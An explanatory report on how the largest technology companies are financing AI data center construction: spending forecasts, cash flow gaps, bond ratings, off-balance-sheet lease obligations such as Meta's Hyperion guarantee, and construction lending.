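Alphabet has the largest commitments, at more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has more than $800 billion, a little under half of it for data center leases that haven't begun. Some leases run for 30 years, while Moody's forecast ends in 2030. If a company pays for a 30-year lease in equal instalments, it pays only a sixth of the total in the first five years.

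Adding Moody's total to Bloomberg's would also count leased data centers twice. If a developer builds a data center for $5 billion and Meta rents it, Moody's total includes the construction cost, and Bloomberg's includes the rent that repays that cost over many years. Electricity contracts raise a similar problem, because they cover a power plant's output and Moody's counts the plant.

Some of the commitments have nothing to do with data centers. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a fuller account of Bloomberg's count, mentions consumer hardware at Meta and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon. Bloomberg left out existing leases and debt, and its figures for Microsoft's purchases and construction are from the end of June. The companies also define commitments differently, so comparisons between them are unreliable.

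Comparing the total with a similar Bloomberg tally from July, which came to about $2.4 trillion, overstates its growth. The July tally covered only four companies, and part of the increase since then comes from adding Oracle.

Even so, the count is useful evidence about the forecast. Companies have now signed contracts for some of the later spending that was undecided in January, and cancelling a contract usually costs more than shelving a plan. Moody's own mid-year tally of such obligations, which uses different definitions, came to $2.8 trillion.

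### Could spending still fall?

Several forecasters expect growth to slow, though none predicts a collapse. S&P generally assumes in its models that in 2028 AI revenue will start growing faster and capital spending will start growing more slowly. In Vanguard's consensus, spending stops growing after 2028 and dips slightly in 2029.

The argument for a sharper fall starts with how much the companies are spending relative to their sales. CreditSights put Oracle's 2026 capital spending at 86 percent of its sales, Meta's at 54 percent, Microsoft's at 47 percent, Alphabet's at 46 percent and Amazon's at 25 percent, and called such ratios "seemingly untenable". A company can't keep raising its spending faster than its sales for many years, so eventually AI has to bring in much more revenue or the company has to cut back.

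According to the Thai news site RYT9, Moody's analysts wrote in November that if cash flow keeps lagging behind investment, higher funding costs could slow spending, especially at companies with less financial flexibility. They also warned that borrowing could become more expensive if investors lose faith in AI. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never earn a return, as Stanciuc noted.

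In JLL's downside scenario, companies pull back from AI, or the economy, power supply or trade restrictions hold back construction. JLL expects that worldwide data center capacity would then grow by 7 percent a year instead of 14, adding about 41 gigawatts by 2030 instead of 97. At JLL's January costs, the total cost would fall from $3 trillion to about $1.3 trillion.

That scenario is hard to reconcile with worldwide data center spending, which is on course to pass $1 trillion in 2026 alone. The scenario would require either a near halt in construction from 2027 or costs far above those JLL assumed.

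The signs of a slowdown are weak. The early purchases that Dell'Oro suspected could reduce later orders, but they would mostly shift spending between years. Oracle told investors in October that it would use supplier financing and customer prepayments to reduce its upfront payments, which could lower its reported spending without reducing the number of servers anyone buys. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts the company expected to "continue investing aggressively", and Moody's doesn't expect demand for AI computing to weaken in 2027.

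Recent history is a poor guide to how far spending could fall. In Vanguard's figures, hyperscaler spending has declined only once since 2020, by 3 percent, from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, and it rose by more than half the year after. But the companies had not yet borrowed on today's scale, so a downturn now could be much worse.

Spending would have to fall sharply to bring the total below $3 trillion. If worldwide data center spending is $1 trillion in 2026, as Dell'Oro expects, and doesn't grow in 2027, it would then have to average less than $333 billion a year from 2028 through 2030. That is two thirds of the roughly $500 billion the world invested in data centers in 2024.

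From "at least $3 trillion", a reader can therefore now conclude only that Moody's doesn't expect a crash of that size. Venkataraman still used the amount in July, two months after Moody's raised its figures for the six companies. The phrase was still accurate, but anyone who took it as a central estimate would have badly underestimated how much money companies need to raise.

In January, Moody's expected the six companies to spend $1.1 trillion in 2026 and 2027, and it now expects at least $1.8 trillion. If the rest of the forecast rose in the same proportion, the five-year total would be about $4.9 trillion. This estimate is crude because it assumes that spending on power plants, spending by Chinese companies and spending after 2027 would all rise at the same rate. But it is close to the $5.4 trillion in Vanguard's consensus and well below S&P's figure, so $5 trillion is a more realistic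 starting point than $3 trillion for judging how much lenders will have to supply.

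## How much can the technology companies pay from their own cash?

The six hyperscalers can pay for about four fifths of their 2026 capital spending with cash from their own businesses. They generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the 12 months to June 2026, which is $156 billion less than the $800 billion Moody's expects them to spend in 2026, according to 观点网.

The group total doesn't show the large differences between companies, which matter because one company's spare cash doesn't pay for another's servers. Oracle and CoreWeave depend heavily on outside money, and during 2026 Alphabet and Meta also began spending more than they bring in.

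### How a profitable company runs short of cash

Operating cash flow is the money a company collects from customers, minus wages, electricity, taxes, interest and its other running costs. The company can use it to build, pay dividends or buy back shares. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending, so a company with free cash flow of zero still needs money from elsewhere to pay a dividend. Moody's accounts for this by comparing capital spending with the operating cash flow left after dividends.

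Alphabet's free cash flow fell to negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even though the company made a profit of $26.2 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

| Alphabet, July to September 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $42.3 billion |
| Capital spending | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion |
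| Money raised by selling notes (bonds) | $28.7 billion |
| Money raised by selling shares | $12.4 billion |

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same three months. Profit differs from cash flow because accountants deduct the cost of a server or building gradually, over the years the company uses it. This deduction is called depreciation. Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for such assets during the quarter but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit. Most of the quarter's spending will therefore reduce profits in later years.

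Part of the shortfall was due to timing, because Alphabet had $17.4 billion tied up in items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and inventory. Its inventory has grown from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion since the end of 2025, possibly because it now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips. Without these timing effects, Alphabet would have had free cash flow of about $8 billion.

Timing won't explain a shortfall in the fourth quarter, though. To meet its 2026 guidance, Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December, more than its operating cash flow would have been even without the $17.4 billion. If it collects as much as it did in the third quarter, free cash flow for the year will be between −$26 billion and −$36 billion. This is probably why Alphabet raised more than four times its third-quarter shortfall and bought back no shares.

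Moody's compares spending for calendar 2026 with cash flow for the year to June, so the cash figure is on average half a year older. Alphabet's operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 percent higher than a year earlier. If the whole group's cash flow grows at that rate, it will reach about $685 billion in 2026 and the gap will be closer to $115 billion. In 2027, the same growth would produce about $775 billion against more than $1 trillion of spending, a gap of at least $225 billion. One company's growth rate is a weak basis for a forecast, but the calculation shows that the gap can nearly double even while cash flow rises quickly.

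### Which companies still cover their spending?

In July 2026, Oracle was the only one of four large spenders with negative free cash flow, according to *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026). The other three, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, had positive free cash flow, though Amazon's was barely so. By the end of October, Alphabet had reported negative free cash flow for two quarters in a row. Amazon has raised its 2026 spending plan by about $20 billion since early in the year, so its small surplus may not last either.

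Meta's free cash flow for the third quarter was −$2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026). The shortfall is small compared with Meta's cash and securities, which Phillips's *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026) puts at more than $82 billion. But IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reports that S&P expects Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, an increase larger than Meta's cash and securities combined.

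S&P also considers Meta less able than its competitors to earn money from AI. Meta has to recover its investment mainly through advertising, while Alphabet can rent computing power to other companies. Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet财报* (2026).

Oracle's cash shortage is larger and began earlier. Its capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by nearly $24 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). Over the 12 months to August, its free cash flow was −$35 billion (东方财富网, 2026, *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望*). Oracle's software and database profits are too small to pay for the data centers it is building. Moody's estimates that its AI infrastructure projects could cost more than $500 billion in total, including chips and leased sites.

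In November, Oracle planned to sell $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares, and it expected this money and its existing cash to last until construction pays for itself in fiscal 2029. That looks tight, because S&P expected cash deficits of nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027 and about $25 billion in fiscal 2028, according to the bond information site BondbloX. The $20 billion would cover less than a third of the $67 billion total. Oracle's plan therefore depends on its existing cash and on the supplier financing and customer prepayments it announced in October.

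CoreWeave has no older business to draw on. It has to obtain GPUs before customers can pay to use them, so the faster it grows, the more it has to borrow.

### How a company sells an unsecured bond

A company that wants to sell bonds hires banks to collect orders from pension funds, insurers and other investors. It promises to pay interest, usually at a fixed rate, and to return the principal on a set date. Rating agencies typically grade the bonds before the sale. Moody's, for example, gave a Baa2 rating to the $10 billion of notes Oracle was planning in November.

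Investors set the interest rate on a company's bond as a margin over the rate on government debt with the same maturity. If a 10-year US government bond pays 4 percent and the margin is one percentage point, the company pays 5 percent. On a $10 billion bond, each extra percentage point costs the company $100 million a year.

Large technology companies usually sell unsecured bonds, which aren't backed by any particular building or server. If Alphabet builds a data center and finds no use for it, it still has to pay its bondholders, and it can use revenue from search advertising. A lender in project finance would have to rely on the empty building for repayment. Unsecured bondholders are worse off in bankruptcy, because lenders with collateral have first claim on the assets that secure their loans. The bondholders share what remains with other creditors.

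Companies with strong credit ratings can borrow this way quickly and flexibly, and the amounts have grown sharply. In 2021, Oracle sold $15 billion of bonds in the second-largest offering so far that year, according to The Star's *Oracle sells US$15bil of debt, drawing two credit rating cuts* (2021). Alphabet raised almost twice as much from notes in the third quarter of 2026, and 凤凰网 reported that the company's long-term debt had risen 479 percent in a year. By July 2026, Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US corporate debt, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon, according to Stanciuc.

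Investors have begun to charge weaker companies much more. In July, Oracle's 10-year bonds already had yields closer to those of debt below investment grade. Its debt has also become more expensive to insure with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. On 12 November 2026, this insurance cost about 3 percent of the insured amount per year, up from less than 0.6 percent a year earlier (Dubitsky, 2026, *AI Patient Zero*). The swap price doesn't change the interest on Oracle's existing bonds, but investors have little reason to buy new Oracle bonds that pay a much smaller margin over government debt.

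The difference is even larger at CoreWeave. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that the company pays about 7 percent interest on 96 percent of its debt because most of its contracted customers have top credit ratings. Buyers of its ordinary bonds, which lack that support, want returns of 15 to 16 percent. At that higher rate, CoreWeave would pay $80 million to $90 million more a year for every $1 billion it borrows.

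CoreWeave was still able to increase the size of a bond sale in April, but MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) reported that the price of its bonds had fallen steeply by October. An unsecured bond is attractive when the whole business is safer than any one of its projects. CoreWeave's lenders evidently trust its customers' contracts more than the company itself, so it relies on loans secured by chips and contracts.

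### The companies' ratings

The table compares Moody's ratings from January with S&P's from later in the year. S&P's AA- is equivalent to Moody's Aa3, and BBB- is equivalent to Baa3, the lowest investment grade.

| Company | Moody's, January 2026 | S&P, July to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa | AAA |
| Alphabet | Aa2 | AA+ |
| Meta | Aa3 | AA-, negative outlook |
| Amazon | A1 | AA |
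| Oracle | Baa2, negative outlook | BBB- |
| CoreWeave | Ba3 | not given |

Moody's rated Amazon two steps lower than S&P did and Alphabet one step lower, but it is more lenient than S&P on Oracle. Moody's changed Oracle's outlook to negative on 28 July 2025, citing debt and increasingly negative free cash flow, according to Investing.com's *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025). Moody's confirmed the Baa2 rating and the negative outlook on 2 November 2026.

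Oracle's plan to raise half of its new money from shareholders may have helped it keep its rating. Oracle never has to repay shareholders, and they bear losses before lenders do. Moody's still kept the outlook negative, citing the enormous cost of construction, uncertainty about how Oracle will finance it, and Oracle's reliance on OpenAI, its largest AI infrastructure customer.

### How higher debt led to Oracle's downgrade

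Rating agencies often measure a company's leverage by comparing its debt with its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), a rough measure of the money available to pay lenders. A ratio of debt to EBITDA above 4 is a sign of financial strain, although analysts calculate it in different ways. Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion was about 4.3 times its EBITDA, according to an analysis carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. The ratio for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta was below 1.

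S&P and Moody's both gave Oracle a negative outlook in July 2025. S&P later expected Oracle to spend $60 billion in fiscal 2027, but Oracle then announced that it would spend $90 billion to $95 billion. Most of the increase came from more expensive components and new contracts, according to the trade site PPC Land. S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit for the year from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion, and on 9 July 2026 it cut the company's rating from BBB to BBB-. S&P said it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required".

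A larger deficit matters because borrowing to cover it could raise Oracle's ratio of debt to EBITDA. The published debt of $129.5 billion, at 4.3 times EBITDA, implies EBITDA of about $30 billion. If Oracle borrowed another $42 billion and its earnings didn't grow, the ratio would rise to about 5.7. To keep the ratio at 4.3, Oracle would have to increase its earnings by almost a third within the year. If it raised half of the money by selling shares and its earnings didn't grow, the ratio would rise to about 5.0.

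New data centers should eventually increase Oracle's EBITDA, but Oracle has to pay for them before customers can use them, so its debt rises first. A rating agency has to judge whether the later revenue is reliable. S&P had doubts, partly because OpenAI accounted for around half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue. S&P also thought Oracle's overall business was getting riskier. Cloud infrastructure made up 27 percent of revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expected that share to reach almost 60 percent in fiscal 2028.

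Dubitsky, who has criticized Oracle's ratings since 2025, thinks S&P acted too late and too mildly. He puts Oracle's leverage at 9.3 and argues that its ratings are six steps too high. That is an extreme view. Swap prices give it some support, but they also rise with general fear about AI and can fall again quickly.

### How much more can they borrow?

At mid-2026, the five largest companies (all but CoreWeave) had about $770 billion of adjusted debt, which is their reported debt plus other obligations that Moody's treats as debt. Borrowing the full $156 billion that the group lacks for 2026 would increase that debt by about a fifth. Moody's expects most of the large technology companies to be able to carry more debt, which is supported by the fact that four of the five owe less than one year's EBITDA.

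But a company with room to borrow can still be downgraded. S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative on 30 October 2026 because it thought Meta's leverage could pass 1.0 in 2027, up from about 0.1 in 2025. Even then, Meta's leverage would be less than a quarter of Oracle's. A one-step downgrade would leave Meta well within investment grade, so lenders would face little extra risk of default. Investors might still want a slightly higher margin on its next bonds.

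Moody's warned that leverage and funding costs could both rise if cash flow keeps trailing investment. Each can increase the other, because higher interest payments reduce operating cash flow, so a company has to borrow more the following year. This effect is still weak for the group as a whole. One extra percentage point of interest on $156 billion of new debt would cost about $1.6 billion a year, or about 0.2% of the group's $644 billion of cash flow. Moody's was more concerned about smaller cloud companies and AI developers that depend on outside money. CoreWeave's borrowing costs are an example of the risk.

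Margins are still unusually narrow across the bond market, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026), so they have plenty of room to widen. If conditions worsen, S&P expects weaker borrowers to pay more and lose access to the market sooner. It forecasts that worldwide bond sales will grow by only 2.7 percent in 2027, while the largest technology companies' borrowing needs will probably grow much faster. These companies would then take a larger share of the money available, although S&P expects investors to have enough for everyone's needs, including data centers.

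Selling shares would let the companies borrow less. Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, although it hasn't announced a sale. Existing shareholders may object, since each new share reduces their stake. Meta's share price fell 7 percent after its October results, and Alphabet's fell more than 10 percent.

The $770 billion also leaves out most of the five companies' $2.8 trillion of other commitments, including $1 trillion for data center leases that haven't started.

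## What do technology companies owe beyond their reported debt?

In mid-2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had about $2.8 trillion of AI-related obligations that weren't on their balance sheets, up from $350 billion in 2023. Moody's published this count in September. All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) breaks it down as follows.

| Obligation | 2025 | Mid-2026 |
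|---|---|---|
| Data center leases that haven't begun | $662 billion | over $1 trillion |
| Purchase commitments | $528 billion | $1.57 trillion |
| Guarantees | $51 billion | $137 billion |

The 2025 figures add up to $1.24 trillion, so the total more than doubled within the year. Leases have kept growing since then. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, added up the five companies' latest filings in November and got about $1.3 trillion for leases alone.

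These obligations are real, but $2.8 trillion is a poor measure of how much the companies owe. It adds up future payments at face value, even those due decades from now. A company that agrees to pay $1 billion a year in rent for 30 years adds $30 billion to the total, although about $14 billion invested today at 6 percent would cover every payment. Like Bloomberg's tally, the total overlaps with the spending forecasts, because servers ordered for 2027 will also count as capital spending that year. Moody's also expects that some commitments will never lead to a payment.

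Other organizations have reached similar totals for a group of seven companies that also includes the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. The rating agency KBRA (2026) counted about $3.2 trillion, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found more than $3 trillion in November. The Fed warned that the amounts are "not directly comparable" with debt.

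### When a lease becomes a liability

A technology company often signs a data center lease years before it can move in. Under US accounting rules, it records no lease liability at that point, because the landlord still has to finish the building and connect the power. The company reports such leases only in a note to its accounts, which gives their total future payments and the period in which they will start. For Microsoft, that period runs from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2034, according to Sean.

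The lease begins when the landlord hands over a usable building. The tenant then records the present value of the promised rent as a liability and the right to use the building as an asset.

The liability includes rent for the years the tenant has firmly agreed to, but it includes rent for a renewal period only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew. Moody's takes this to mean more than 70 percent certain (*Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, 2026).

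The renewal rule seldom mattered when US data center leases ran for 10 to 15 years. Some AI leases now run for only four years, with options to renew. That initial term matches the life of the main computing equipment, which Moody's puts at four to six years. A tenant that renews will usually have to buy new servers too, so it can reasonably argue that it doesn't yet know whether it will want to renew.

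Four years of rent does not cover the cost of a building designed to last decades, so the landlord and its lenders want more protection. The tenant can give them a residual value guarantee. If the tenant leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed sum, the tenant pays the difference, sometimes up to a cap.

Companies normally record a guarantee at its estimated value when they give it, but US rules make an exception for a residual value guarantee in a lease. The tenant records an expected payment only if it is "probable", which requires both that the lease is likely to end and that the building is likely to be worth less than the guaranteed amount.

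Together, the two rules can keep both the later rent and the guarantee off the balance sheet. If a tenant thinks it has a 60 percent chance of renewing, that is too low for it to include the later rent. But its chance of leaving is only 40 percent, so a payment under the guarantee isn't probable either. The tenant will still have to either renew and pay the rent, or leave and pay under the guarantee if the building has lost value.

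### The same building under two leases

Suppose a data center rents for $1 billion a year, paid at the end of each year, and the interest rate is 6 percent. One tenant signs a 20-year lease. Another signs a four-year lease with options to renew for up to 20 years in total, and guarantees that the building will be worth at least $9 billion if that tenant leaves after the fourth year.

| | 20-year lease | Four-year lease with renewals |
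|---|---|---|
| Rent disclosed before the lease begins | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| Liability when the lease begins | $11.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Total paid if the tenant stays 20 years | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Total paid if the tenant leaves after four years and the building is worth $6 billion | $20 billion, minus any rent from a subtenant | $7 billion |

The second tenant can leave for $7 billion, so it makes sense for its liability to be smaller. But the tenant will pay more than $3.5 billion unless it leaves after four years and the building has kept its value.

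### Meta's Hyperion data center

Meta used this structure for Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana with just over two gigawatts of capacity. In October 2025, it formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80 percent and Meta 20 percent. They agreed to share about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). That sum covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, but apparently not the servers.

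Beignet Investor LLC, a special-purpose vehicle, borrowed $27.3 billion by selling debt to buyers including the bond manager PIMCO. S&P Global Ratings rated the debt A+, one step below its rating of Meta itself (*Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*).

Accounts differ on who owns Beignet. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports that Meta and Blue Owl own it jointly. But S&P describes Beignet as Meta's partner, and Meta says the debt finances part of the capital Blue Owl raised, so Beignet probably belongs to Blue Owl's side.

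Beignet's debt exceeds 80 percent of the development costs by $5.7 billion. Much of that difference is probably for interest, because the leases don't begin until 2029. At an assumed rate of 6 percent, interest on the debt would be about $1.6 billion a year.

According to Meta's filings, which Moody's quotes, each building's lease has a first term of four years and can be renewed for up to 20 years in total. The rent for the first term is $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. If Meta renewed for the full 20 years at the same rent, it would pay about $62 billion, five times the commitment it discloses.

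Meta also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and declines over time. At the end of 2025, Meta judged that a payment wasn't probable, so it recorded no liability.

The guarantee is why a four-year lease can support such a high rating. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) says rating agencies give little or no value to renewals that the tenant is free to refuse. But when a highly rated technology company backs its lease with a residual value guarantee, the bond's rating follows the tenant's. The law firm advised on the Hyperion financing, so it knows such deals well but also earns fees from them.

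Meta's auditor, EY, found it "especially challenging" to decide whether Meta should consolidate the venture, which would mean including all of its assets and debts in Meta's own accounts. Meta owns only 20 percent, but under US rules the decision also depends on who directs the venture's most important activities and who bears its losses. Meta manages construction and the property, and GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) notes that Meta knows how to run data centers while Blue Owl is an investment company. EY accepted Meta's decision not to consolidate but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgments that doesn't imply an error.

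### What would each party lose if Meta left early?

Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, after the first four years, when the guaranteed value has fallen to $25 billion and the campus is worth $15 billion. (Both amounts are invented for this example.) Meta would owe $10 billion under the guarantee, on top of the $12.3 billion of rent it had already paid. It would also have to move its servers or write them off, and its 20 percent stake would lose value.

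Blue Owl's investors could lose most of the money they put in. The guaranteed value starts only $0.7 billion above the debt, so the guarantee mainly protects the lenders. If the gap stays that small, repaying the debt would leave little for the investors.

The lenders would get their money back as long as the guaranteed value was still higher than the debt and Meta paid in full. But according to Meta's filing, it has to pay only if certain other conditions are also met. Any debt left after the 16th year would have no guarantee, although Meta could by then have signed up for the last four years.

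Meta would be most likely to leave the two-gigawatt campus in Louisiana if it needed much less computing power than expected. Other technology companies might be cutting back at the same time, so few would want the campus. It would then be worth less just when Meta had to make up the shortfall, and Meta's own business might also be doing badly.

The guarantee also gives Meta a reason to stay. In the example, Meta would pay $10 billion immediately to leave, or about $12.3 billion to stay and use the campus for another four years. It would probably renew unless it had very little use for the buildings. David Gonzales, who co-wrote the Moody's report on leases, told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction".

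Meta has since used the same structure in El Paso, Texas. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* reports that funds managed by BlackRock will own 80 percent of that venture and use $12.5 billion of debt. Meta's lease has an initial term of four years and four renewal options. Meta's guarantee starts at about $13 billion, which is slightly more than the debt, as at Hyperion.

### What do rating agencies add to debt?

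Moody's normally adds a lease to a company's adjusted debt when the lease begins and treats the rent as interest. At the end of 2025, leases that hadn't begun totaled $662 billion, or 113 percent of adjusted debt. Moody's will add less than $662 billion to adjusted debt when these leases begin, because it will count them at their discounted value.

Moody's can also make a non-standard adjustment if it thinks the recorded liability is too small. It would estimate whether the tenant is more likely to renew or to pay under the guarantee, then add the expected cost. In February, it said it would probably do so where the difference was clear, but it hadn't yet announced an adjustment for Hyperion.

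S&P, which Beignet had hired to assess the deal, took a more lenient view in October 2025. It said the campus's importance to Meta would normally be a reason to treat the project's debt as Meta's own, but that Meta's freedom to leave was enough reason not to. S&P also added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal had valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. It said it could change this later.

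When S&P rates the bonds, it relies on the guarantee if the campus loses value, but when it measures Meta's debt, it assumes the campus won't lose value. The two approaches are consistent as long as a large loss is unlikely. But the appraisal is weak evidence of what the campus would sell for after its only tenant left, especially if demand for AI had fallen, so Moody's approach seems safer.

The choice currently makes little difference for Meta. Adding the full $28 billion would increase the five companies' combined adjusted debt by less than 4 percent. IFR considers the issue more serious for Oracle because its rating is weaker.

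S&P has since become stricter about such promises in general. According to The DESK, it now adjusts hyperscalers' debt for obligations that behave like debt, even if accountants classify them differently. *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) lists the obligations S&P tracks, including leases, power contracts, chip financing and guarantees for other companies. S&P compares these commitments with EBITDA and sets a different limit for each company. Microsoft's could reach about one year's EBITDA before endangering its AAA rating, while Oracle's could reach 4.5 times EBITDA before S&P might cut the company below investment grade. Amazon is on course to pass the limit for its AA rating by 2027 unless its earnings grow faster or it spends less, although a rating committee could still decide against a downgrade.

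The Oracle downgrade in July shows how hard these adjustments are for outsiders to follow. PPC Land reports that S&P added $260 billion of leases that hadn't begun and $13 billion of purchase obligations, mostly for electricity. But S&P also forecast that Oracle's debt would be around 4.5 times its EBITDA in fiscal 2027. If that debt included the full $260 billion and the $129.5 billion already reported, Oracle would need EBITDA of about $87 billion, nearly three times its recent level. S&P must therefore count much less than $260 billion for that year, probably because it adds each lease at its discounted value when the lease begins.

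### Are the companies hiding debt?

An analyst at a large bank told IFR that technology companies use these deals simply to keep construction costs off their balance sheets. But Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the practice is legal, that companies often disclose the obligations in notes to their accounts, and that many of these obligations will move onto the balance sheet once the data centers open.

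For ordinary long leases, this defense is convincing. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Meta's quarterly accounts, lists $182.88 billion of leases that hadn't begun by the end of March, and gives when they will start and how long they last. By the end of June, the total was $278.99 billion, according to BTW Media. In July, Meta signed another $68 billion of leases with terms of 18 to 20 years, and rent for the full terms will count toward the recorded liability. Hyperion's first-term rent is only about 4 percent of the June total, so short renewable leases don't explain most of the growth in Meta's obligations.

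The defense is weaker for Hyperion. Meta discloses the renewal options and the guaranteed value in its notes, so a careful reader can see that the deal could cost far more than $12.3 billion. But Meta doesn't have to disclose how much it expects to pay under the guarantee. It could also go years without updating its disclosure, even if the campus lost much of its value. Moody's wants companies to report large changes in the expected payment, because an increase would warn investors of trouble before any payment became probable.

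Some obligations may not be visible. On 19 October 2026, Mark Habib, S&P's global head for digital infrastructure, told reporters it was safe to assume "there is more (debt) out there that we are not seeing" (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). He was discussing deals in which hyperscalers in effect guarantee large construction projects or smaller AI companies. S&P may not know about such a liability if the hyperscaler doesn't report it and S&P doesn't rate the deal. Habib had no estimate of the amount and saw no need to change any ratings, so his remark justifies caution but doesn't show that the hidden debt is large.

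Defenders can also argue that these deals transfer real risk to investors. At Hyperion, the transfer is small at first. The guaranteed value of $28 billion is slightly more than the development costs, so Meta would bear almost all of an early fall in the value of the campus. As the guaranteed value declines, the owners and lenders take on more of the risk. Under an ordinary long lease, by contrast, the tenant owes rent for the whole term and the landlord bears the risk that the building is worth little afterwards.

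Even when a deal moves risk to investors, outsiders may find it hard to tell who holds it. The Federal Reserve found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of data center debt. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that this lack of transparency can make a market selloff worse.

"Hidden" fairly describes the expected cost of some guarantees, but not the more than $1 trillion of leases. The leases are a problem mainly because of when the rent is due. Oracle's leases will begin by fiscal 2029, and S&P doesn't expect the company's free cash flow to turn positive until that year.

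## How do lenders finance a data center while it is being built?

Much of the more than $1 trillion in leases that haven't begun is for data centers that developers are still building, largely with borrowed money. Moody's Ratings (2026) notes that tenants won't take control of some of these sites for two to three years. Until then, the buildings earn little or nothing, so lenders pay out billions of dollars relying on a future tenant's promise to pay rent.

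*Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, cites a forecast by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that the world will spend $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2028. The hyperscalers' own cash flow would cover part of that, and the remaining $1.5 trillion would have to come from outside investors and lenders.

### From land to first rent

A developer starts with land and an application to the local utility for power. The utility studies whether its grid can carry the extra load, and some utilities want a deposit before the second part of the study. Carl Beardsley, who heads data center capital markets at JLL, explains in ION Analytics' *JLL report plots course through choppy 2026 data center markets* that the developer may then have only 60 to 90 days to pay another large deposit or lose its place in line. Many utilities also require take-or-pay contracts,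 under which the customer pays for electricity whether it uses it or not.

The developer usually has no tenant at this stage, so it pays with its own money or its shareholders'. Investors who join before the utility has confirmed the power supply take more risk and get a larger share of the profit. Once the utility has confirmed it, the developer has more options for borrowing or bringing in new shareholders, but lenders generally wait for a pre-lease before making large loans.

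Once a tenant has signed, the developer puts the land, permits and lease into a special-purpose vehicle, which becomes the borrower. The lenders take a mortgage on the site. They also take an assignment of the lease, which lets them collect the rent themselves if the borrower defaults.

Banks pay out a construction loan in stages. The contractor finishes a piece of work, an engineer typically checks it for the lenders, and the vehicle draws enough of the loan to pay the bill. The vehicle owes interest only on what it has drawn, and it usually borrows that interest too, because it has no income yet. If the project stops early, the banks can refuse further payments but are left with a half-finished building.

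When the building is complete, the tenant accepts it, installs its servers and starts paying the full rent. The vehicle repays the loan from the rent or replaces the loan with longer-term debt, often bonds backed by the lease.

Lenders often finance a campus in phases. The developer DataBank got a $2 billion construction loan in April 2026 for the first three of eight buildings in Red Oak, Texas, and added $650 million in June, according to The Real Deal's *DataBank lands more than $1B boost for Red Oak data center megacampus* (2026). Most loans are far smaller. S&P Global (2026) estimates that lenders committed about $122 billion to US data center properties in 2025. The average loan was $1.2 billion but the median was $40 million, because a few very large deals account for most of the money.

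### Why the tenant matters more than the developer

Project finance lenders can't count on the developer's other assets, so they would rather lend to a little-known developer with Microsoft as its tenant than to a rich developer with a weak tenant. Many hyperscalers also sign triple-net leases, in which the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, leaving nearly all of the rent for lenders and owners.

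The developer's stake is often small. At Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle has leased, about 20 banks agreed to lend roughly $18 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). Blue Owl, which owns the developer, has about $3 billion in the project, a person familiar with it told Reuters (BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026)). On those figures, debt covers about 86 percent of the cost. If the campus were worth 15 percent less than it cost, Blue Owl's stake would be gone and the banks would start to lose money in a sale. The banks are relying far more on Oracle's rent than on the property's value.

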